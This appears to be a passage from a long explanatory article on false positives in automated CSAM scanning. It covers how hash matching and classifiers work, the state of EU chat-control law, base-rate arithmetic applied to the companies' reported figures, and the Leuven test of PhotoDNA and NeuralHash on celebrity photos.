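# False positives when private content is scanned automatically at population scale

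## How private content is scanned and what counts as a false positive

Several large internet companies use software to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the emails, chat messages, photos and videos that people send through their services. The software checks everyone's content, whether or not the sender is under suspicion. When it finds something, the company reports the user, which can help police identify an abused child or an offender. Microsoft checked 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). The report covers Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo (a social app popular with teenagers).

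The software sometimes flags content that is not CSAM. Such a flag is usually called a false positive, but companies, police forces and campaigners use the term to mean different things, so their published error rates are hard to compare. The same problem would arise with software that searched personal computers for other rare content, such as prohibited AI models.

### One photo, from upload to investigation

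Suppose a mother in Dublin emails her sister a photo of her two-year-old playing naked in a paddling pool. The email company's software computes a hash of the photo, a short fingerprint made from the file, and compares it with the hashes of images that analysts have already identified as CSAM. The mother took the photo that afternoon, so it isn't one of those images, and the comparison will almost certainly find no match. Some companies also run a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category. A classifier may well give this photo a high score. If the score passes the company's threshold, the software flags the photo.

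A human reviewer may look at it next, but press accounts differ on whether EU law requires this. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* (2026), a German news agency report, says companies may forward a case only after a person has verified it. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* (2026) says this claim is too broad and that the express duty of human confirmation applies mainly to new material, meaning images not listed before, and to suspected grooming, where an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. The preamble of the current law, in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), fits Kosmo's reading because it describes companies reporting a known image when the software returns a match, without mentioning a reviewer in between. The paddling-pool photo is new, so on this reading somebody at the company has to confirm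 it.

If the reviewer takes it for CSAM, the company sends a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, and may suspend the mother's account. All five companies in the European Commission's report do this. In 2024, NCMEC's reports concerning the EU contained 2.65 million images, videos and other files.

NCMEC passes the report to police in the country concerned, here Ireland. Officers there assess whether the picture shows conduct that may be an offence under Irish law. If it does, the report is criminally relevant. They also check whether the report contains enough information to investigate, such as an IP address that an internet provider can still link to a household. If it does, the report is actionable. Police normally investigate only reports that pass both checks, and an investigation can mean searching the home and seizing phones and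 computers. The paddling-pool photo should fail the legal assessment if it has not been ruled out earlier, but by then a reviewer and a police officer have looked at it, and the mother may have lost her email account.

### How the software looks, and where

Matching finds copies of files already on a list. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so it matches only exact copies, and cropping or re-saving a picture is enough to avoid a match. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA gives similar-looking pictures similar fingerprints, and the software declares a match when two fingerprints are close enough. This catches altered copies, but it can also flag an unrelated picture whose fingerprint is close to a listed one. Computer Weekly's *EU Parliament rejects Chat Control message scanning* (2026) reported that researchers have manipulated harmless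 images so that PhotoDNA flags them. The European Parliament's text defines a hash as a "unique, non-reconvertible digital signature", though "unique" describes a cryptographic hash far better than a perceptual one.

Developers train a classifier on examples, and it then scores pictures that no analyst has seen, without needing a list of known images. This is the only automatic way to find newly made abuse images. Google and Yubo told the European Commission that they use classifiers to find new child sexual abuse material, and Yubo also looks for grooming. For text, the European Parliament's preamble allows software to search only for patterns that point to concrete grounds for suspicion, such as an age difference between two users together with signs that one of them is a child. A classifier's output is always an estimate, and somebody has to choose the score at which content is flagged.

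Either method can run on the company's servers if the company can read the content, as it usually can with email. End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, prevents scanning on the servers because the sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it.

Client-side scanning works around encryption by running software on the user's own phone or computer, where it checks content before encryption or after decryption. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community, cites a 2021 paper in which cryptography and security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. It also cites the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child-protection organisation, which says that the technology for matching known images is effective, already in use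 and compatible with privacy. The two positions only partly address each other, because the researchers object to where the software runs and how much it can access, while the IWF defends the matching itself.

### Four things that people call a false positive

The software can match a file to an unrelated listed image. For example, a holiday photo can have a perceptual hash close to that of a listed image even though the pictures have nothing in common. The error is only in the comparison, and a reviewer who opens the photo should see it at once.

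A false positive can also come from misjudging what a picture shows. A classifier may score a young-looking adult as a child, or a tired reviewer may make the same error. Hash matching can repeat such errors. If an analyst adds a lawful picture to a hash database by mistake, the software will keep finding perfect matches to it for years. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the European Commission that their analysts check items or hashes in these databases.

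Other pictures show exactly what everyone says they show but break no law, such as a photo of a naked toddler in a pool. Intimate pictures that two sixteen-year-olds send each other are a harder case, because the European Parliament's text leaves policy on consensual sexual activity among minors to the member states. The same picture could be lawful in one country and an offence in another, but the company's software treats it the same way in both.

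Finally, police receive reports that they cannot use. The picture may show real abuse, but the report contains no IP address, or the internet provider has deleted the records linking the address to a customer.

Strictly, a false positive is an item that a scanner flags although it is not what the scanner looks for. Mistaken matches and misjudged pictures are both false positives. A lawful picture of a naked child is also one if the target is illegal material, but not if the target is "pictures of naked children". A report of real abuse with a dead IP address is not a false positive, even though police can do little with it. Readers of the counts that police in Ireland, Switzerland and Germany have published have to ask which of these cases each count includes.

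### False positive rate and precision

"Error rate" is ambiguous too. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the scanner flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the scanner looks for, and one minus precision is therefore the share of flags that are wrong. Take 1,000 images, with invented numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 36 | 4 | 40 |
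| Harmless | 24 | 936 | 960 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The scanner flags 24 of the 960 harmless images, a false positive rate of 2.5%. Of its 60 flags, 36 are right, so its precision is 60% and 40% of its flags are wrong. Both figures are accurate, so a company could advertise the scanner with the 2.5% and a critic could attack it with the 40%. The scanner also misses four CSAM images (false negatives). Lowering the threshold to catch them would typically flag more harmless images as well. The base rate, the share of all scanned items that are CSAM, is 4% here but far smaller in real traffic.

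Google reported an error ratio of 0.54% to the European Commission for 2024, because human reviewers did not confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged that year. In 2023, the ratio was 1.14% (18 of 1,576). The ratio is the share of flagged items that reviewers did not confirm, or one minus precision, so it does not show how often Google wrongly flags the photos it scans. It may also include perfect matches to bad entries on the list, since reviewers can reject those too.

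Yubo counts the cases flagged as grooming in which its moderators took no action, 13% in 2024 and 20% in 2023. Meta divides the number of items it restored after users appealed by the total number it had acted on, which gives about 1,800 out of 1.5 million in 2024, or 0.12%. That count leaves out users who never appealed and those who appealed and wrongly lost, so the figure probably understates the share of wrong flags. Meta's 0.12% and Google's 0.54% don't show that Meta's software is more accurate than Google's.

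None of the five companies reported enough data to calculate a false positive rate. The calculation requires both the number of harmless items scanned and the number wrongly flagged, and only LinkedIn and Microsoft disclosed how much they had scanned. LinkedIn's error ratio was zero out of zero, and Microsoft said its data was insufficient to calculate one. EU law also requires companies to report errors for each technology, but they supplied only totals, so nobody can separate hash-matching errors from classifier errors where a company uses both.

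### The state of European law

EU law protects the confidentiality of electronic messages. Since December 2020 that protection has covered webmail and messaging apps, so companies need an exemption to scan messages on those services. The EU created a temporary exemption in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026. A week before that date, Parliament refused a further extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and the exemption lapsed.

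The exemption came back in July even though more members of Parliament voted to reject the revived text than to keep it, 314 against 276 by Kosmo's count, because rejection at that stage takes an absolute majority of all members. Parliament did add a restriction. The exemption no longer covers messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* (2026). The words "will be" exclude client-side scanning before encryption. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 23 July, and the exemption, which permits scanning but doesn't require it, now runs until 3 April 2028. It affects only part of what reaches police, since 36% of US companies' reports come from private messages, according to Computer Weekly, citing the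 Commission.

The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, and Parliament and the Council were still negotiating over it in early December 2026. Parliament insists that searches target individual users, with a judge's approval, and cover known material only, as Rudl reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). The Council wants to let companies continue general scanning. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable summarised in the anoni.net overview, at least nine governments want that scanning to cover new material and grooming, while some would stop at known images. The outcome would greatly affect the number of errors, because a search confined to suspects and known images would include few harmless accounts and would not need a classifier.

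It is now less clear whether encrypted content will be left out, as the negotiators provisionally agreed in June. netzpolitik.org's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) describes a document, leaked on 1 December, in which the Irish government, as chair of the Council, proposes to drop the express protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning after all.

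That same week, more than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2026) quotes their claim that, for new CSAM and grooming, it is not currently possible to "build a reliable system with error rates below a few percent". The IWF's chief technology officer has dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works, and its head of policy told TechRadar in July that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem.

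The member states' ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December. The negotiators had planned to finish on 8 December, but netzpolitik.org considered that far from certain. If they fail, the temporary exemption stays in force until April 2028.

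## Why rare targets and large volumes produce many wrong flags

The dispute in Brussels over whether to scan everyone or only suspects is partly about false positives, as well as privacy. With the same software and settings, nearly half of the flags can be correct when police scan suspects' devices, but fewer than one in a thousand when a company scans everyone's messages. Almost everything people send is harmless, so at that volume even a tiny error rate produces a huge number of wrong flags.

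### A 99% accurate test whose positive results are mostly wrong

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to explain the problem. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and the test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If a doctor tests a million people, 100 of them are ill and the test finds 99. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 people who test positive are ill, or about 1%. Axelsson admitted that this result surprised him. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

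Axelsson studied software that searches a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Only 2 records in 100,000 would then relate to an attack. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even software that caught every attack could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson had to guess the number of break-ins, but several of the systems for which he found published test results had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high by his standard.

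Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, had the same problem with a model that detects malicious commands on Windows computers. Its accuracy in testing averaged 99.4%. In one trial it detected all 83 malicious commands, some of which came from its training data, while Microsoft's built-in antivirus software detected eight. When Stamp ran the model on live commands from real machines, it produced far more false positives than he had expected, which he attributed to the base-rate fallacy. Malicious examples were so scarce that he had generated artificial ones to balance his data, but malicious commands were still scarce on the live machines.

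### The formula

Call the base rate π, the share of CSAM that the scanner detects t, and the false positive rate f. Among N items, πN are CSAM, and the scanner flags πtN of them. The remaining (1−π)N items are harmless, and the scanner flags (1−π)fN of those. Precision, P, is therefore:

**P = πt / (πt + (1−π)f)**

When Bayes' theorem is applied to a scanner, the number of items scanned, N, appears in every term and cancels out, so volume has no effect on precision, the share of flags that are correct. If 40% of a scanner's flags are wrong on a thousand items, about 40% will be wrong on a billion if the mix of items is the same. A larger share of flags are wrong when the targets are rarer, and wrong flags affect more people as the volume grows.

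Half of all flags are wrong when πt equals (1−π)f. For a rare target, 1−π is close to 1, so this happens when f is about πt. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore very low if one item in 100 is CSAM but far too high if one in a million is. For 90% precision, f has to fall to about πt/9, and for 99%, to about πt/99.

Finding more of the CSAM helps much less than lowering the false positive rate f, because the detection rate t can't exceed 1, whereas f varies by factors of thousands or millions across real and proposed scanners. In Axelsson's example, with one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, raising t from 70% to 100% raises the share of alarms that are real from 58% to 66%.

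### Microsoft's 9.6 billion items

Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion images and videos in 2024 and identified over 26,000 as CSAM. That is about 1 in 370,000, or 0.00027%, the same ratio the European Commission calculated for 2023. The software looked only for known images, using PhotoDNA and MD5, and Microsoft combined it with manual review.

If all 26,000 were true finds, πt is 0.00027%, which we can calculate without knowing how many images the software missed. Microsoft has not published its false positive rate, so the values of f below are assumptions. The lowest, 1 in 50 billion, is the upper limit that the European Commission quotes for PhotoDNA, based on testing. When f is 1 in 370,000, half the flags are wrong.

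| Assumed false positive rate (f) | Wrong flags in a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.2 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 9,600 | 73% |
| 1 in 370,000 | 26,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 96 million | 0.03% |

A scanner with a false positive rate f of 1 in 10,000 clears 99.99% of harmless pictures, yet 37 of its flags would be wrong for every one that was right. Overall accuracy is no better a guide to how reliable the flags are, because software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9997% of Microsoft's items correctly.

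Precision also changes when the same software moves to another service. LinkedIn told the European Commission that it scanned about 49 million images and videos from the EU in 2023 and 2024 and found three that were CSAM, or 1 in 16 million. A scanner with an f of 1 in a million would also have produced about 49 wrong flags, so its precision would have been 6%, compared with 73% on Microsoft's services.

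The European Commission overlooks this when it discusses a classifier from Thorn, a US non-profit that develops detection software. Thorn says the classifier can reach 99% precision, and the Commission adds that this means a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be true only if at least one image in eleven is CSAM. That might be the case in a test collection, but the share in private messages is far lower. At that false positive rate, Microsoft's volumes would produce 9.6 million wrong flags, and precision would be about 0.3%.

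Critics can make the reverse mistake. Computer Weekly's *Proposals for scanning encrypted messages should be cut from Online Safety Bill* describes a paper in which Ross Anderson and Sam Gilbert, of the University of Cambridge, criticised an internal European Commission estimate. The Commission had assumed a 10% false alarm rate and one million grooming messages, and expected 100,000 false alarms. Anderson and Gilbert replied that people in Europe send 10 billion text messages a day, so a 10% rate would mean a billion false alarms.

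Who is right depends on what the 10% measures. If the software flags 10% of harmless messages, Anderson and Gilbert's figure follows, and the European Commission applied the rate to the wrong group. But if human reviewers reject 10% of the flags, a million flags would contain 100,000 wrong ones, as the European Commission said. Yubo's 13% for grooming is the share of flags that reviewers rejected, so multiplying it by all the messages on Yubo would not give the number of wrong flags.

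### How the risk adds up for one person

People send and store thousands of pictures, and each harmless one could be wrongly flagged. If the scanner flags a harmless picture with probability f, and errors on different pictures are independent, it flags none of n harmless pictures with probability (1−f)^n. The chance of at least one wrong flag is therefore 1−(1−f)^n, which is very close to nf when nf is small.

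Suppose 100 million people each have 10,000 harmless pictures. Both numbers are invented, though 10,000 pictures is not unusual for a phone used for several years.

| Assumed f | Chance of at least one wrong flag | People affected out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.00002% | 20 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 63 million |
| 1 in 100 | practically 100% | practically everyone |

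In practice, a classifier's errors are correlated. If a father takes fifty nearly identical photos of his daughter in the bath, a classifier that gives one of them a high score will probably give most of the others a high score too. In *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, Vera Wilde (2026) gives one reason, which is that image classifiers learn whatever features happened to go with the label in their training data, and these may not be the features a lawyer would look for. She reports that classifiers for material seized by police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia have flagged babies in nappies, and also flowers. A classifier that tends to flag flowers will repeatedly flag someone who often photographs them.

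This concentrates the errors on fewer people. Suppose that f is 1 in 10,000 and that each person's 10,000 pictures fall into 200 groups of 50 lookalikes, with the software flagging either all or none of the pictures in a group. The average is still one wrong flag per person, as it was with independent errors. But only about 2% of people now get any wrong flags, and those who do usually get 50. Fifty flags on one account look like strong evidence against its owner, even though they may all come from a single mistake about a group of similar pictures.

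If a lawful picture is on the hash list by mistake and goes viral, hash matching can flag many people in error. Meta told the European Commission that it has an alert system to make sure somebody reviews these high-volume clusters of matches. An average false positive rate from a year without such a cluster would not predict one.

### What changes when only suspects are scanned

The formula shows why errors depend so much on whether a scan covers suspects or everyone. Suppose police scan material from people they already suspect, one item in 100 is CSAM, and the classifier detects 90% of it and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are CSAM, and the classifier finds 90 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless items. Precision is therefore 90 out of 189, or about 48%.

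A false positive rate of 1% on Microsoft's traffic gave a precision of 0.03%. A classifier that produces too many wrong flags for a company to handle can still be useful to a detective, who would have had to go through the seized phone anyway. Wilde reports false positive rates of 5% to 7% for the research classifiers in North Rhine-Westphalia, whose developers accepted these rates because missing evidence on a seized device is worse than flagging something wrongly. At 6%, with the other assumptions unchanged, precision on the seized phone would be 13%. On Microsoft's volumes, the same rate would produce 576 million wrong flags a year.

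The one-in-100 figure is an assumption, and the base rate would be much lower for a suspect with ten illegal pictures and 50,000 family photos. Targeting also can't find offenders whom nobody suspects. This is the main argument for scanning everyone, and calculating precision doesn't rebut it.

### Better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers

Although Wilde is critical of general scanning, she writes that better models, higher thresholds and more review capacity all reduce the false-positive problem of scanning everyone. She is right that each of these helps, but how much of each would be needed is a separate question.

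Suppose that engineers improve a classifier so that f falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, with no loss of detection. On Microsoft's volumes, this would remove 86 million wrong flags a year, but precision would still be only 0.3%. For half of the classifier's flags to be correct, f would have to be about 3,700 times lower than the original 1 in 100.

A company can lower the false positive rate f faster by raising the threshold, but then it finds less. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts f from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and also cuts detection from 90% to 50%. If the 26,000 finds were 90% of the CSAM in Microsoft's traffic, the stricter setting would find about 14,400. It would still produce 960,000 wrong flags, and precision would be 1.5%. How much detection a company must give up to reach a tolerable f depends on how well the classifier separates abuse images from similar harmless ones.

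Reviewers remove wrong flags only after the software has made them. If f is 1 in 100, they would have to check 96 million items a year. One person checking 1,000 items a day for 220 days a year gets through 220,000, so the work would take about 440 full-time reviewers. A company of Microsoft's size could pay them, so this is more feasible than critics sometimes suggest. However, strangers would be looking at 96 million harmless private pictures a year.

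Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they catch all the CSAM but wrongly confirm one in 1,000 of the harmless pictures they review. They would then pass on 96,000 harmless pictures along with 26,000 pictures of CSAM, and nearly four out of five reports would be wrong. If the software's false positive rate f were 1 in a million, the same reviewers would pass on about ten harmless pictures. Human review therefore works well only when the software is already accurate.

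Even the rate of one mistake in 1,000 may be optimistic for this job, since each reviewer would see a real case about once every four days. Axelsson cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships which suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. Nobody had tested this in computer security when he wrote, and checking pictures differs from watching a control panel, but reviewers would probably still become less alert after seeing thousands of harmless pictures.

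Even perfect software would lead to some wrong accusations. Wilde describes about 2,300 cases in 2024 in which prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to investigate because the people reported had done nothing wrong. Somebody had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post real abuse material. The software identified the images correctly, so these cases were not false positives for a CSAM scanner. A prosecutor still had to read every case, in a unit whose 13 prosecutors each complete well over a thousand investigations a year.

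### The objection that the flood never came

The best argument against this arithmetic is that companies have scanned images for many years and the predicted disaster has not happened. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* (2023) says that opponents made the same prediction about PhotoDNA, and "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". The charity itself uses image matching to get tens of thousands of pictures removed from the internet every day. The charity also complains that scientists demand an "acceptable" number of errors without naming one, and points out that society accepts speed cameras and airport scanners even though they make mistakes.

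For known images, the published figures mostly support the charity. Microsoft reversed its initial decision on 22 items in 2024 and recorded no complaints from the EU. If those 22 were all its wrong flags, f would be about 1 in 436 million and precision 99.9%. That error rate is roughly a hundred times higher than 1 in 50 billion, but a reversal may not mean the match was mistaken, since the list itself could include a lawful picture. The number of wrong flags could also be higher than 22, because Microsoft can only count the mistakes that somebody noticed.

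Google's error ratio of 0.54%, or one wrong match for every 182 right ones, suggests the same conclusion. If CSAM was as rare in Google's traffic as in Microsoft's, f would be about 1 in 67 million. LinkedIn's figures are less informative, but even if all three of its finds were mistakes, it would have made one wrong identification per 16 million items.

The objection therefore holds for values of f up to about 1 in a million. At that rate Microsoft would have had around 26 wrong flags a day worldwide, which its reviewers could handle easily. At 1 in 370,000, half of the flags would be wrong. At 1 in 10,000, there would be 2,600 wrong flags a day, and the charity's argument would fail unless reviewers were catching the errors unnoticed. Nothing in the companies' figures suggests that image matching works anywhere near that badly. In September 2024, an open letter from 304 scientists, which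 Reuter published in *Wissenschaft schlägt wegen neuem Chatkontrolle-Vorschlag Alarm*, warned that some designs would produce a very large number of false positives even for known images. The scientists were writing about scanning on users' devices and were also worried about people deliberately manipulating harmless pictures. The figures from Microsoft and Google don't support their warning for the matching that the companies already run on their servers.

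The charity's experience is weaker evidence about private messages. Its tool searches the web for known CSAM, which probably makes up a far larger share of the pictures it checks than of the pictures in family emails. The same software has better precision when the base rate is higher.

The good record of image matching is also little evidence that classifiers are accurate. ECLAG (2023), a coalition of child-protection organisations, lists as a myth the claim that detecting new CSAM will lead to many false positives. But in September 2025 more than 500 scientists wrote that no machine-learning algorithm can detect unknown CSAM "without committing a large number of errors", as quoted by the anti-scanning campaigner Patrick Breyer in *‘Danger to Democracy’*.

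Yubo's figures suggest that both sides' claims are too sweeping. An error ratio of 13% means that the software's flags were right about seven times as often as they were wrong, so by the formula f must have been well below πt. A company that uses a classifier voluntarily can raise the threshold until its moderators can handle the number of flags. The software then misses more grooming and new abuse images, and these misses don't appear in the figures. A law that required companies to find most of the new material would greatly limit how far they could raise the threshold, and f would then depend on how good the classifier is.

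The charity also objected to the scientists' 2023 claim that scanning the messages on a single app in the EU would generate "millions of errors every day", and asked where the number came from. If the app carries a billion messages a day, a tenth of Anderson and Gilbert's total for Europe, two million errors a day would require an f of 1 in 500. That rate is inconsistent with the record of image matching. But it would not be surprising for software that looks for new material, since Wilde reports 5% to 7% for research classifiers tuned to miss as little as possible.

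The charity is right that "acceptable" needs a number, and we can calculate one with the formula. If Europeans would accept 100 wrong flags a day among 10 billion messages, the false positive rate, f, could be at most 1 in 100 million. If they also wanted nine out of ten flags to be right, the software would have to find at least 900 real cases a day.

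## Errors in matching images against a list of known files

PhotoDNA's supporters say it errs once in 50 billion, which would easily meet a limit of one wrong flag per 100 million harmless pictures, but nobody has published the test behind that number. In 2026, two cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium reported that the software can match unaltered photos of different people. How often it does so depends heavily on how strictly it compares pictures and how many images are on the list.

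### Turning a picture into numbers

*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple perceptual hash. The method turns a photo grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid of squares. It averages the brightness of each square, then forms a 25-digit hash by recording a 1 for each square brighter than the average of all 25 and a 0 for each darker one. Saving the photo again at lower quality hardly changes which squares are bright, so the hash stays the same or changes by a digit or two.

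A hash like this describes how light and dark are arranged in a picture, and pictures of different things can have the same arrangement. Ofcom points out that photos of two different hamburgers might match if they look very similar, while two very different photos of the same hamburger should not.

PhotoDNA works on the same principle with more detail. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the likely steps from the available information. The software converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, so even a 12-megapixel photo becomes 676 grey pixels. It divides these into 36 overlapping squares of 6 by 6 pixels. In each square, it measures how much the brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically, which gives four numbers between 0 and 255. Together, the 144 numbers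 form the hash.

To compare two hashes, the software calculates the distance between them, usually in the way one would calculate the distance between two points on a map. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, uses a much shorter hash to explain this. In his example, from Farid, in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, the hash is just the average red, green and blue in the picture. A photo of a welder has the hash (92, 88, 73) and a photo of a sunflower has (155, 153, 17). The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences:

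**d = √((92−155)² + (88−153)² + (73−17)²) ≈ 106**

If somebody resizes the welder photo and its hash becomes (91, 88, 73), the distance to the original is 1. The software declares a match when the distance is below a chosen threshold, so with any threshold between 1 and 106 it would recognise the resized welder photo without confusing it with the sunflower. PhotoDNA can use the same formula with 144 differences instead of three.

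### What the distance threshold does

With millions of pictures, no distance threshold completely separates copies from different pictures, because some altered copies are further from their originals than some unrelated pictures are from each other. Raising the threshold matches more of the copies but also more of the unrelated pictures.

Steinebach measured this with 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses, resized to 400 pixels on the longer side. He made some copies with JPEG compression and others with nine rows and nine columns of pixels cropped from the edges. The table gives the share of copies that PhotoDNA recognised and the share of photos it matched with a different photo.

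| Threshold | Compressed copies recognised | Cropped copies recognised | Photos with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.8% | 16.5% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.6% | 56.0% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.6% |

Compression hardly affects matching at any of these thresholds, but cropping does. At 150, the software misses five out of six cropped copies. At 225, it finds nearly all of them, but six of the 2,000 photos match the wrong picture. Steinebach considered 150 to 175 a good compromise. He also warned that a service checking billions of images against a longer list than his might need a lower threshold. Microsoft hasn't said which threshold or distance formula it uses.

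A strict threshold hinders the search for offenders less than the table suggests. Farid said in an interview on the *Safeguarding Podcast* (Fairbrother, 2021) that people who trade in this material have hundreds or thousands of images, so one match is enough to get a warrant for the rest. Suppose somebody uploads 20 listed images, all cropped as in Steinebach's test. At a threshold of 150, the software would find at least one of them about 97% of the time if the misses were independent. But about 17 of the 20 would get through, and Farid also said that PhotoDNA's purpose was to stop the pictures from circulating, for the sake of the children in them. Every missed copy matters for that purpose, which is a reason to set the threshold higher and accept more false matches.

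### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that in 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set four requirements for any future technology for finding child abuse images. It had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly classify an image as child pornography at most once in 50 billion, correctly classify at least 99% of real cases, and reveal nothing identifiable about the image.

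When Fairbrother read these requirements to Farid in 2021 and said they were "set up to fail", Farid agreed. He said that any one of them would have been impossible with the technology of the time, and even in 2021. He was talking about software that could recognise any abuse image, including new ones. He had suggested looking only for copies of pictures that people had already checked instead. Yet a few minutes later he gave almost the same number for PhotoDNA, which he said was distinct "on the order of one to approximately 50 billion", without saying how anybody had measured this.

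Farid had already told a US House committee, in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), that PhotoDNA's hashing had an "expected error rate" of about 1 in 50 billion. He contrasted this with a Facebook system that distinguished broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy, and argued that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude to compete. The testimony contains no test, calculation or source for the 1 in 50 billion figure.

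The European Commission then presented the number as a test result. Its 2023 report on the temporary scanning law put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". In November 2025, the Commission repeated the estimate, with a footnote to Farid's testimony, which gives only the "expected error rate" and no account of the testing. The report's conclusions repeat the figure without calling it an estimate.

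The number could still be right, since Microsoft may have run tests it never published. Other figures for the same software are just as hard to check. Steinebach mentions an NCMEC study that put PhotoDNA's false positive rate below 1 in a trillion, and suspects the study may have mixed measurements with mathematical assumptions.

### The test on 202,599 celebrity photos

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested the claim on CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 celebrity photos. They chose faces because these are common both in abuse images and on phones. They ran PhotoDNA from leaked code, without knowing how it works internally, and say their results are accurate for the version now in use. They calculated the distance between every two photos and sorted the matches into pairs that look the same to a person and pairs that don't. At least 4,629 images in the collection were duplicates or near-duplicates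 that the software should match.

They also tested NeuralHash, which Apple developed for its 2021 plan to check photos on users' devices before they reached iCloud. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism but left the software on its devices. NeuralHash produces 96 bits, and the researchers counted only exact matches. Their study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, reports these results for unblurred faces:

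| | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches | 1 | 32 | 12 |
| True duplicates missed | 24.1% | 17.8% | 64.7% |

The single false match at the stricter PhotoDNA setting had a distance of 144. Another way of measuring distance, which earlier researchers had recommended, gave worse results. NeuralHash also did worse on blurred photos, with 270 false matches among the heavily blurred ones. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was investigating solutions. Its 2021 plan would have flagged an account only after about 30 matches.

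Neither program produced a false match on a second collection, which was made up of photos without people. The researchers' analysis of NeuralHash suggests why. If a hash separates pictures well, each of its bits should be 1 for about half of them. All 96 bits came close enough to this for photos without people. For faces, 30 of them had the same value in more than 65% of the photos, and many bits also tended to change together. The researchers report similar observations for PhotoDNA. Most portraits have a face in the middle, so the parts of a hash that would distinguish a beach from a car are often nearly the same for two actors.

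The researchers say their results contradict Steinebach, who found no false matches below a distance of 200. The results conflict less than this suggests, because Steinebach ran far fewer comparisons. His larger test compared 600 randomly chosen pictures with a collection of 160,000, for about 96 million comparisons, while the Leuven test made about 20 billion. If PhotoDNA had falsely matched his pictures as often as it did photos of celebrities at a threshold of 175, he could have expected 0.15 false matches, so finding none was the likely result. His pictures were also more varied, which would have made false matches rarer.

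The share of missed duplicates, 24.1%, is harder to interpret. The 4,629 images include some with a different colour filter and some that show the same person in a very similar pose. Two photos taken a second apart are not copies of one file, so software that looks for copies need not match them. Steinebach's test used real copies, and PhotoDNA missed only 1% to 2% of the compressed or resized ones at a threshold of 150, but it missed most of the cropped ones. So 24.1% may well be too high for copies that nobody has tampered with and far too low for cropped ones.

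### How the errors grow with the list

The Leuven test compared photos with each other, whereas a company compares each photo with a list. To apply the test's results to list matching, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated an equivalent hash length, n′.

In an ideal hash of n bits, all 2ⁿ possible values are equally likely, so two different pictures have the same hash with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. PhotoDNA's 144 numbers take up 1,152 bits, so if it were ideal and required exact matches, false matches would almost never happen. It isn't ideal, because faces produce similar hashes, and it has to accept near matches to find altered copies. The researchers therefore asked how short an ideal hash would have to be to produce as many false matches as they had observed.

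Let N be the number of different photos and q the number of photos involved in a false match. One photo meets N−1 others, so the chance that it matches at least one of them is:

**q/N = 1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ′)^(N−1)**

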